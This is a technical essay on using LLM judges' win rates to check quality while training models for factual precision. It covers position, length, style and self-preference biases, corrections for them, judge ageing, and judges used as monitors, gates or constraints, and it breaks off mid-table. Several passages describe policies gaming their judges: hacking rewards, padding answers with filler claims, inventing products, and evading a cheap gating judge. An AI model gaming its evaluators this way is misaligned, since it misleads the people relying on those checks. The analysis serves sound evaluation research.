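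Newer judges do not reliably show less position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at comparisons of summaries in which the judge chose the same position before and after the summaries were swapped. The judge chose the second position in 64% of these comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% with GPT-4o-mini and 99.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B.

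Some of these reversals are random. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of Arena-Hard answers several times with identical instructions, at the temperature setting meant to minimise randomness. Between any two runs, the outcome changed on about 21% of prompts, even though each outcome combined judgments from both answer orders. The overall score moved by only about a point, because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. But random changes favour neither position, so they cannot explain a split of 52% against 1%.

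A script that always puts the policy's answer first can produce a badly wrong win rate. With the article on top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first answer in about 76% of its verdicts, so a policy exactly as good as its starting model would have appeared to win about 76% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders stops the bias from favouring either model, but a pair whose verdict reverses when the answers are swapped then counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 40% of pairs reverse and the policy wins 40% of the rest, the win rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 44%. On 805 prompts, that is still more than four standard errors below 50%.

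Judging each pair once in a random order also removes the bias on average, but with more sampling error. The judging toolkit *JudgeArena* (2026) offers both-order judging and a single-pass mode for large sweeps, which requires fewer judgments. The single pass is acceptable for a team with 20 checkpoints to test, as long as the script randomises the order.

In the experiments by Zarei and colleagues, letting the judge declare ties made its overall verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. When the judges instead rated separate qualities such as fluency, allowing ties and asking for a written analysis before the verdict cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But much of that consistency came from ties, and the same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons. With so many ties, a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

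### Length

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, which often look more complete. People have the same tendency, but it doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that text length significantly predicted the gap between human and LLM judgements on Chatbot Arena.

Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of their summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by only about 14 words on average. They then used a program to count the words and prompt the model to rewrite any summary more than 10% off its target length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original wins were probably deserved, since a longer summary has room for more facts. The rewriting may also have changed the content as well as the length.

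Simply changing the model's instructions can have an even larger effect. Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers under different instructions with its own standard answers. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, although its knowledge and skill were the same.

The judge's bias toward longer answers can create a false loss when training shortens the answers and hide a real one when training lengthens them. A bonus for the number of supported claims risks hiding a loss, because the judge may favor answers that filler claims have made longer.

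### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's correction, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With P as the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer, it has the form

ln(P / (1 − P)) = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + prompt term

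The model term measures how the policy compares with the baseline apart from length. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. Because tanh flattens out, each additional hundred words has less effect than the last. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, the script sets the length term to zero, recalculates P for every prompt and averages the results.

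Suppose the model term is −0.30, the length coefficient φ is 0.60, and the policy's answer on a typical prompt is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.60 × 0.76 = +0.46. Ignoring the prompt term, the log-odds are +0.16, which gives a win rate of 54%. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.30 and the win rate is 43%. The raw win rate is above 50% only because of the judge's length bias.

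A policy with a model term of zero and answers shorter by the same amount has log-odds of −0.46, which gives a raw win rate of 39%. Its length-controlled win rate is 50%, so the correction removes the whole apparent loss.

Published training runs show changes in both directions. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with three kinds of reward from an LLM judge: a direct score from 1 to 10, a comparison with a reference answer, and a score based on a rubric written for each prompt. The table shows how many points each model gained on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the evaluation judge.

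| Starting model | Reward | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct score | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | comparison | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rubric | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct score | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | comparison | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | rubric | 10.2 | 16.3 |

Controlling for answer length removes more than half of Llama's gain from the rubric, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. The same correction raises Qwen's gain from the rubric by six points. Qwen's three rewards look almost equally good on the raw win rate, but their length-controlled gains range from 8.5 to 16.3 points.

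### When extra length is extra help

The correction treats the effect of length on the verdict as a distortion, so it may remove some real improvement when the extra length is useful. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

Dubois and colleagues' length correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the ranking from human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. If the correction mostly removed real differences in quality, agreement with people should have fallen. This is a good argument for using it to rank ordinary chat models. The argument is much weaker for a policy whose reward has pushed it towards extreme brevity, because users may have lost useful content along with the length. When such a policy answers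 a request for the history of a canal in one sentence, the length-controlled win rate estimates how it would do if that answer were as long as the starting model's, but the user still gets only one sentence.

The estimate is also unreliable when the policy's answers are nearly always much shorter than the baseline's, because the regression then has almost no data near equal lengths and has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them.

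Dubois and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this problem. They kept GPT-4's answers where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, appropriately low for mostly useless answers, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a small penalty on large values of φ, which AlpacaEval now uses, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A policy trained with a precision reward could develop a milder form of this pattern, giving full answers where it is confident and a single safe sentence everywhere else.

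A simpler correction did far worse on this test. It averages the win rates for two groups of prompts, those where the policy's answer is longer and those where it is shorter. Truncating the policy's answers raised this score by 40.8 points, because the few answers that were still good made up one of the two groups and so received half the weight.

A team should therefore report both the raw and the length-controlled win rate. If the two lead to different conclusions, the team can run another comparison. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting models for longer or shorter answers when the data lack variety, and the team can do this with the starting model. If the policy loses to the starting model's brief answers, brevity alone can't explain the loss. If it ties with the brief answers but loses to the normal ones, the team has to decide whether its users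 want brevity.

### Formatting and confident style

Judges also react to how an answer looks. *From Lists to Emojis* reports preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis, and shows that adding less than 1% of biased data can create a significant format bias. Even a slight tendency in the training data may therefore be enough to give a judge such preferences.

Arena-Hard's correction, called style control, started on Chatbot Arena. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

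ln(P / (1 − P)) = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

Each style feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. A 20-token gap in length (tokens are word fragments) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Ranking the models by their strengths alone amounts to setting all the style terms to zero, as AlpacaEval does with its length term.

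In a regression on human votes, LMSYS found coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists. Controlling for one feature at a time can therefore attribute one feature's effect to another.

Li and colleagues tested style control with an LLM judge by giving the model being judged, Llama-3.1-70B, different style instructions. Asking for more detail raised its raw Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7. A version told to use more formatting scored 44.9 before style control, about the same as the ordinary version, but almost seven points below it afterward. Either the instruction made the content worse, or style control subtracted more for formatting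 than the judge had added.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas style control shares its coefficients across all the models in the regression. Sharing helps when the policy's answers are nearly all short, because other models' answers provide the variation in length needed to estimate the effect. But it assumes that style affects the judge's verdicts on the policy's answers in the same way as on other models' answers.

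Neither method can adjust for an unmeasured feature. A script can count headings, but a confident tone is harder to measure, and recent numbers on how much it sways LLM judges are scarce. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the features adjusted for in human votes. Training a policy deliberately against a judge can also find weaknesses that the measured features don't cover. One such policy from Liu and colleagues, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts with style control switched on.

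In the quality check, the direction of the bias depends on how training changes the policy's style. Training that leads the policy to present its facts in neat lists under headings may raise its win rate and hide a loss of substance, while training that leads it to write plain, cautious sentences may lower its win rate even though the content is just as good.

### Preference for familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or answers from related models. It may arise because judges recognise their own text, as earlier work cited by Zarei and colleagues found. It is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, or may treat every challenger leniently.

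Dubois and colleagues report that on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo provides the baseline answers, Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% with itself as the judge. Only a few points of this 13-point difference are likely to be self-preference, because Mistral Large also gave three other models win rates between 4 and 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did.

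Li and colleagues also found a small effect, with GPT-4 Turbo ranking OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's lower. In the more recent summary experiments, gpt-oss-120b both wrote and judged summaries, and Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference compared with the other judges. This result covers only one judge on one task, so it can't rule out the bias elsewhere.

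The policy and the starting model begin as the same model, so a judge's preference for familiar text favors neither at first, but training can change this. If the starting model learned from answers written by the judge's family, its answers may resemble the judge's own, and a policy that moves away from that style then appears to get worse. The same happens more directly when a team uses the starting model itself as the judge. If the reward comes from a model related to the evaluation judge, training may instead pull the policy's style towards that judge's and hide a decline in quality.

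The usual correction is to choose a judge unrelated to either side. Huang and colleagues used a large Qwen model for rewards and GPT-4o for evaluation, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove biases that the two judges share.

### Credit for plausible falsehoods

A judge without access to evidence must rely on memory, so it may miss a false statement in fluent prose, whereas it can easily see that an answer is too short or badly written. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found that LLM judges prioritized style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate measures of world knowledge or instruction following.

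This matters most when the narrow reward is factual precision. Suppose the starting model's account of the canal contains four false claims that the judge doesn't detect, and the policy has learned to leave them out. The judge doesn't reward the policy for omitting them and may penalise its shorter answer, so an improvement can look like a loss. If the reward is for something other than accuracy, the policy may start making fluent false claims, and the judge will miss the damage if it doesn't detect them.

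One correction is to have the judge rate accuracy separately from qualities such as fluency. *Style Over Substance* reports that this substantially improved LLM evaluations of factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. The judge still has to recognise the errors, so giving it retrieved evidence would probably help more than asking it for a separate score.

Telling the judge to put accuracy first is easier, but its benefit is uncertain. When Yorke did this, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, compared with about 20% when the instructions stayed the same. The overall score moved by only half a point. Without correct labels for nearly all the prompts, the experiment can't show whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

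Other changes to the instructions had larger effects. Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without written reasoning, while also dropping several other instructions, lowered the score by 4.1 points, mostly by producing more ties. On a benchmark of this size, a drop that large could be mistaken for a real change in quality, so a team that edits its judge's prompt during a run should judge the earlier checkpoints again with the new prompt.

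### How judges age

Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the answers it grades change. During training or validation, it may spot one set of models' mistakes well, such as obvious arithmetic errors. If later answers contain subtler mistakes, the cues it relied on stop working.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They divided nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so every comparison had a known right answer. They fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods for each.

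All nine judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Outdated training data caused at least part of this drop. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were more accurate than the original judges on the same test pairs in all nine settings, by up to 7.6 points. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

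The retrained judges were nearly as accurate as before on the weaker models' solutions, and sometimes more accurate, so updating a judge reduces its accuracy on older answers only slightly, if at all. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training, in one case by about ten points. A judge validated on one set of prompts may therefore be less accurate on the prompts used for the quality check.

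These experiments compared different models, whereas a quality check follows one policy through training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured a judge on a policy's answers during training. The judge estimated the probability that each answer to a mathematics problem was correct, averaged over both orders of the answer options, and the policy received this probability as its reward. Over 100 training steps, the gap between the judge's estimates and the true results stayed stable. When the policy trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. So a judge need not become less reliable during a short run, but reliability on ordinary problems doesn't guarantee reliability on hard ones.

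Ageing is dangerous for the quality check because it can keep the win rate steady while quality falls. In the earlier example, a judge with 75% accuracy reported a true win rate of 40% as 45%. Suppose that later in the run the policy's true win rate has fallen to 37%, and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 69%, a decline close to the largest that Singh and colleagues measured. The judge now reports

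0.69 × 0.37 + 0.31 × 0.63 = 0.45

The true loss has grown from 10 points to 13, and the reported win rate hasn't moved.

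## Monitoring, stopping, and adding the judge to the reward

The harm from a judge's errors depends on how the team uses its verdicts. A mistaken verdict changes the policy if it is used in the reward, rather than only misleading the people who read it in a report. The table lists six ways to use the judge, from least to most involved.

| Placement | What the judge sees | What follows a bad verdict |
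|---|---|---|
| Report after training | the final policy's answers to held-out prompts | the team holds the policy back or trains again |
| Monitor | each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts | someone investigates |
| Stopping or selection rule | each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts | training stops, or the team picks another checkpoint |
| Gate | every answer written in training | the answer earns nothing, whatever its narrow reward |
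| Weighted term | every answer written in training | the answer misses a bonus |
| Constraint | every answer written in training | the answer misses a bonus, and a low win rate makes the bonus bigger |

The judge is an evaluation judge when its win rate is used only for reporting, monitoring or deciding when to stop training. It becomes a training judge once it is added to the reward as a gate, a weighted term or a constraint.

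### Reports and monitors

Measuring the win rate only after training is simple, but it detects problems late. A final win rate of 46% shows that the policy ended up worse than the starting model, but not whether it was better than that model at step 200. If nobody kept the earlier checkpoints, the only remedy is to repeat the run.

A monitor compares the reward with the judge's verdicts at every checkpoint, so the team can see when they start to diverge. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) makes this comparison prompt by prompt for small policies, about the size of GPT-2. Most of them were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The data cover 61 checkpoint measurements. Two outside judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 10. Abahana then compared the answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints,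 which gave 1,920 transitions. A transition counts as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the first judge's score fell. Abahana used the second judge only to flag disagreements.

In one such transition, the prompt was about tax software. The earlier answer included H&R Block and TurboTax, and the later one included made-up products called UberTax and LyftTax. The reward rose, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's fell from 7 to 4.

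Hacking was most common under "aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty. It occurred in 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%). Both scores rose in 26 transitions, both fell in 27, and the reward fell while the judge's score rose in 30. In the other 136, at least one score did not change.

These counts are less alarming than the percentage. If the reward and the judge's score had moved up or down independently, the 120 transitions in which both moved would have split into four groups of about 30, and a group of 37 would not be unusual. Each judge rated each answer only once, so some of the 37 are probably noise. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the number of hacking transitions in the whole study fell from 127 to 86.

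In 3 of 12 training settings, the checkpoint averages showed no hacking although individual prompts did. This is a reason to keep per-prompt results, though noise would produce the same pattern. Abahana also fitted a model to predict which prompts would show hacking at the next checkpoint. It caught 79% of the cases, but only one in six of its alarms was correct. Its strongest predictor was a high current score from the first judge. A score that is high partly by luck tends to fall at the next checkpoint, so the model may have been predicting these chance drops more than hacking.

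A monitor is also useful only if its alarms lead to action. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) connected a monitor to automatic countermeasures. They trained models against fixed judges and collected human ratings at ten checkpoints. In the summarisation runs with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61, and the monitor raised an alarm at the fourth checkpoint. Across the study, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before the policy's human win rate fell below 50%. When alarms triggered changes, such as a 20% cut in the scores of answers that exploited formatting, the human win rate was 60.4%, compared with 52.1% without these changes.

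Part of this monitor needs no human ratings. It changes an answer's layout, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and checks whether the judge's score depends more on layout than on content. Used alone, this test caught only 14% of confident falsehoods, because changing the layout doesn't remove them. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 70%. The layout test is therefore weakest on the errors that matter most for a policy trained on factual precision.

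### Stopping and selection

A stopping rule commits the team in advance to acting on a bad result. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested their checkpoints on ten benchmarks of general ability and stopped training if the score on any of them fell by more than 10%. Only two of the ten, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use an LLM judge to compare open-ended answers. The others cover skills such as mathematics and coding, so the rule did not depend on a judge alone.

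The same percentage limit is stricter on some benchmarks than on others. If the 10% is relative to the starting score, Qwen3-8B could fall 5.5 points on AlpacaEval, from 54.7 to 49.2, which is about three standard errors. On Arena-Hard, where it started at 18.7, it could fall only 1.9 points, slightly more than one standard error. Chance alone could therefore stop a healthy run, and testing on ten benchmarks makes this more likely. A better rule would set each limit according to the benchmark's sampling error and the loss the team is willing to accept.

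How well a stopping rule works also depends on when the policy is tested. The model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on the percentage of supported claims finished 23% below its starting score on AlpacaEval, far beyond the limit. Either they did not apply the rule to that run, or the score fell that far between two tests.

Stopping training leaves the faulty reward in place, so the team keeps only the improvement made up to that point. With several rewards, even the best stopping point is a compromise because each reward stops being a useful guide at a different value, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

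Selecting the checkpoint with the highest win rate favours lucky scores, as described earlier, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If a team tries ten settings of the KL penalty and picks the best of 200 checkpoints instead of 20, the top score that luck alone would produce on 805 prompts rises from about 53% to about 55%. The team has also begun to optimise against the judge, even though the judge is not part of the reward.

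### A bonus or a gate

A weighted term adds the verdict to the narrow reward:

reward = precision + w × (1 if the answer beats the baseline, otherwise 0)

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues included a judge term of this kind in their reward for factuality. Suppose a win over the baseline adds w = 0.1 to the reward, and the policy writes two answers to the same prompt. The first has a precision of 0.79 and loses to the baseline, and the second has a precision of 0.68 and wins. Their rewards are 0.79 and 0.78, so training favours the answer that lost. The bonus can offset a precision gap of at most 0.1, and here the gap is 0.11.

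A gate pays out the precision only if the answer wins. The table shows what each rule does to the pair.

| Rule | Precision 0.79, loses | Precision 0.68, wins | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 0.79 | 0.68 | the loser |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | the loser |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.88 | the winner |
| Gate | 0 | 0.68 | the winner |

GRPO can magnify even this lead of 0.01. If these two answers were the whole group, dividing by the standard deviation would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a lead of 0.5. In a larger group, the effect depends on how far apart the other rewards are.

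The gate guarantees that a winning answer earns more than a losing one, but it also makes the judge's mistakes much more harmful. When the judge wrongly rejects a good answer, the answer loses its whole reward, rather than the 0.1 it would lose with a bonus of that size. A fully accurate answer that loses the comparison therefore earns less than a winning answer in which only 5% of the claims have support.

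*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a milder gate, based on one by Pyatkin et al. A program first checks whether the answer meets the stated constraints. An answer that passes gets a basic reward, plus a bonus if the judge scores it above the judge's average score. A wrong verdict from the judge affects only the bonus, but an answer just above the threshold gets the same reward as an excellent one.

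*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against hard gates from a driving simulation. The benchmark score becomes zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. The model scored 0.651 before RL. Training on this score lowered that to 0.612, while treating the main safety rules as adjustable constraints raised it to 0.774. Girgis and colleagues explain that a single violation removes the whole reward, so the model can't learn from the rest of the drive. However, weighted sums with equal weights scored only 0.445 and 0.490, so badly chosen weights can do worse than a hard gate.

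Some pipelines also use a gate to save money. A cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a way this fails under training, which it calls gate escape. The policy's harmful answers move to cases where the cheap judge is confidently wrong, so they never reach the stronger judge.

### When every answer wins or every answer loses

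Yes-or-no verdicts cause a further problem under GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. If the policy writes G answers to a prompt and k of them beat the baseline, the standard deviation of the verdicts is

√(k(G − k)) / G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when the reward consists only of such verdicts, this number also sets the size of the learning signal. The number is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers win, and zero when all win or all lose.

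In a weighted sum, the judge's verdict cancels out when it is the same for the whole group. If all eight answers win, each reward and the group mean rise by 0.1, and if all eight lose, none gets the bonus, so the advantages depend only on precision in both cases. The judge therefore has no influence where the team needs it most, on prompts where every answer has become worse than the baseline.

With a gate, if every answer in a group loses, all the rewards are zero, and so are all the advantages. *ExTra* (2026) notes that when a group's rewards are equal, only the KL penalty, if the team uses one, still contributes to the update for that prompt.

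Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a winning answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of winning, a group of 8 contains no winner 43% of the time, and a group of 64 only about 0.1% of the time. At that win rate, a group needs about 28 answers to get within 5% of the signal from an unlimited group, according to the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

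*DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full. Doing the same with a quality gate would save computation. But a win rate calculated from the remaining prompts would leave out those where every answer lost.

The judge can instead compare the policy's answers with one another. In one version of *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's win rate is its reward. In nearly every group, some answers do better than others, so the reward nearly always provides a training signal. But the win rates in each group always average 50%, even if all the answers are terrible, so this reward cannot keep quality from falling below the starting model's level.

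### A weight that adapts

A constraint removes the need to guess the weight. The team sets a target for the win rate, and training raises the weight while the policy is below the target and lowers it while the policy is above. Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises

precision + μ × (win rate − target)

while adjusting μ, the weight on the judge's verdict, after each step:

new μ = max(0, μ + η × (target − measured win rate))

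η sets how fast the weight μ changes, and the maximum keeps μ from becoming negative. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of update as standard in constrained training on human preferences.

Suppose the weight μ is 0.10, the step size η is 0.5, the target win rate is 50% and the measured win rate is 44%. The new weight is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13. In the earlier pair, the winning answer now gets a reward of 0.68 + 0.13 = 0.81, which is more than the loser's 0.79, so training favours the winner. If the win rate then rises to 53%, the weight falls to 0.115.

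*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used this method to make a 7-billion-parameter model more helpful while limiting harmful answers. The paper compared the adaptive weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive weight, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%. The rounds also added new human labels and new attack prompts, so the adaptive weight explains only part of the drop.

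The method needs a good target. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 for everyday conversation with two narrow rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for having the same intent as the reference. For each reward, they found the value beyond which further increases made the replies worse by other automatic measures. Their best method held both rewards at those values and otherwise kept the policy close to the starting model. Targets 10% lower limited the improvement, and targets 10% higher brought back overoptimisation. A team could similarly cap factual precision at the level where the win rate started to fall in a trial run, but finding that level still takes a measure of quality that the team trusts.

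Noise in the win rate can also disturb the weight. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five points, enough to move μ by 0.025 in the example, nearly as much as the deliberate step of 0.03. Averaging over several steps reduces the noise but delays the response. Moskovitz and colleagues found that a weight with too much momentum stayed high long after the policy had met its target. They kept momentum low and limited the range of the weights. Their best method used a range of −1 to 1, so a negative weight could push a reward back down to its target.

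Because GRPO rescales the combined reward, the judge can outweigh precision on one prompt but not on another, even with the same weight μ. Suppose precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 in a group of 16 answers, and half the answers win. The verdicts then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so with μ at 0.13 they contribute 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065, more than precision does. If only one answer wins, they contribute about 0.03, less than precision.

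Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each part separately and then applying the weights. They tested this on school mathematics problems, with a reward for short solutions and constraints on correctness and format. With a 7-billion-parameter model, combining the rewards before standardising them produced solutions that averaged 120 tokens, and 73.1% were correct. Standardising first produced solutions that averaged 257 tokens, and 88.7% were correct. Both versions used adaptive weights, so these were not enough by themselves.

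The program in that experiment had access to the right answers. An LLM judge in the same role can only keep its own verdicts, which may be wrong, at the target. A target for the average also allows heavy losses on some prompts if wins on others offset them.

### What the judging costs

Using the judge in the reward takes far more judgments than using it as a monitor. Checking 20 checkpoints on 805 prompts in both orders takes 32,200 judgments. A modest training run of 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, takes about a million if the judge compares each answer with the baseline in both orders. The table shows how the number of calls per prompt grows with the group size G.

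| Method | Calls | 10 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | G | 10 | 64 |
| Random pairs, both orders | G | 10 | 64 |
| Each answer against the baseline, both orders | 2G | 20 | 128 |
| Every pair, one order | G(G − 1)/2 | 45 | 2,016 |
| Every pair, both orders | G(G − 1) | 90 | 4,032 |

Comparing every pair of answers soon becomes impractical, and *Think Before You Score* (2026) gives this as a reason to score answers separately during training. But separate scores often tie, as Landesberg's experiments showed, and ties reduce GRPO's training signal.

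Several methods avoid comparing every pair of answers in a group. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into random pairs, judges each pair in both orders and drops the pairs whose verdict reverses. *IRPM* (2026) cites two others: a knockout tournament, which needs roughly G log G comparisons for a group of G answers, and a method that compares the answers with one sampled from the group, which needs about G. *RewardAnything* (2025) ranks the whole group in a single call, though the judge still has to read every answer. *Think Before You Score* points out that when an answer's reward is based on only a few comparisons, it depends on which other answers it was compared with.

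The cost gives teams a reason to use small judges for the reward. Small judges tend to make more mistakes, and the policy has many chances to find those mistakes during training.

### What the win rate still proves

Adding the judge to the reward can prevent a loss of quality, but the judge's win rate is then no longer independent evidence that quality was maintained. The win rate may rise only because training optimized for the judge's preferences, even if the answers did not improve.

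Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with an LLM judge's quality score as the only reward. The model's AlpacaEval score held steady at 55.0, whereas the reward for supported claims had lowered it. But the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while the reward for supported claims had reduced it to 40.6%. Accuracy had little effect on the judge's score. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

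The instruction-following experiment with the milder gate had a similar result. Rewarding the judge's verdict generally raised the quality score, which came from the same judging prompt, but a method without a judge in the reward did better on 10 of 11 measures for one model and 7 of 11 for the other. The gap between a judge's scores and other measures can be much wider. When Ackermann and colleagues used a small judge's marks for mathematics as the reward, the marks rose sharply after test accuracy had peaked.

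Under a constraint, the training judge's win rate is even less informative, because the adaptive weight μ pushes it towards the target whether or not readers would agree with the verdicts. The weight is more informative. If μ settles near zero, the policy is meeting the target without help. If μ must keep rising to hold the win rate at 50%, the narrow reward is pulling the policy away from what the judge prefers, and the team has a reason to examine that reward. To find out whether the answers are still good, the team needs a judge or human raters whose verdicts were not used in training.

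## What the win rate caught and missed in training for factual accuracy

Training for factual accuracy is a good test of the win rate as a quality check, because researchers can measure accuracy separately and see what the win rate adds. The most detailed results come from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about its own knowledge before answering, and measured a win rate for each of five versions of the reward.

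### The reward and its two judges

An answer in the wrong format earns −1. Any other answer earns

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the training judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of checkable claims in the answer and F is the number with support. VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and checks them against web search results, supplies both counts. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and the judge's verdict matter.

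The first term is factual precision with one added to the denominator. This prevents division by zero and removes the advantage of one-sentence answers. In the Suez Canal example, the single safe sentence would score 1/2, or 0.5, and the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 would score 20/26, or 0.77.

The policy can still raise the precision term by adding safe statements. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41, or 0.732. Adding one more supported claim, however trivial, raises the score to 31/42, or 0.738, because false claims become a smaller share of the total. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds only another 0.0003. Most of the reward for filler claims therefore comes from the precision term and remains even if the detail term is removed.

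In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts on that subject. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

The judge term is meant to discourage such answers. The training judge is the starting model, prompted to write its own answer to the question and then decide whether that answer or the policy's is better. This avoids running a separate model for the baseline answers, but the judge's own answer is identifiable and the two always appear in the same arrangement, so self-preference and position bias can both affect the verdict. The prompt also includes an instruction not to check facts, which is sensible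 because VeriScore already checks them.

For evaluation, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-4o, with AlpacaEval's template and fact-seeking prompts from six datasets. They did not use GPT-4o's verdicts to compute the reward.

### What the win rate caught

The table gives averages over the six datasets. The claim counts are per answer.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
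|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
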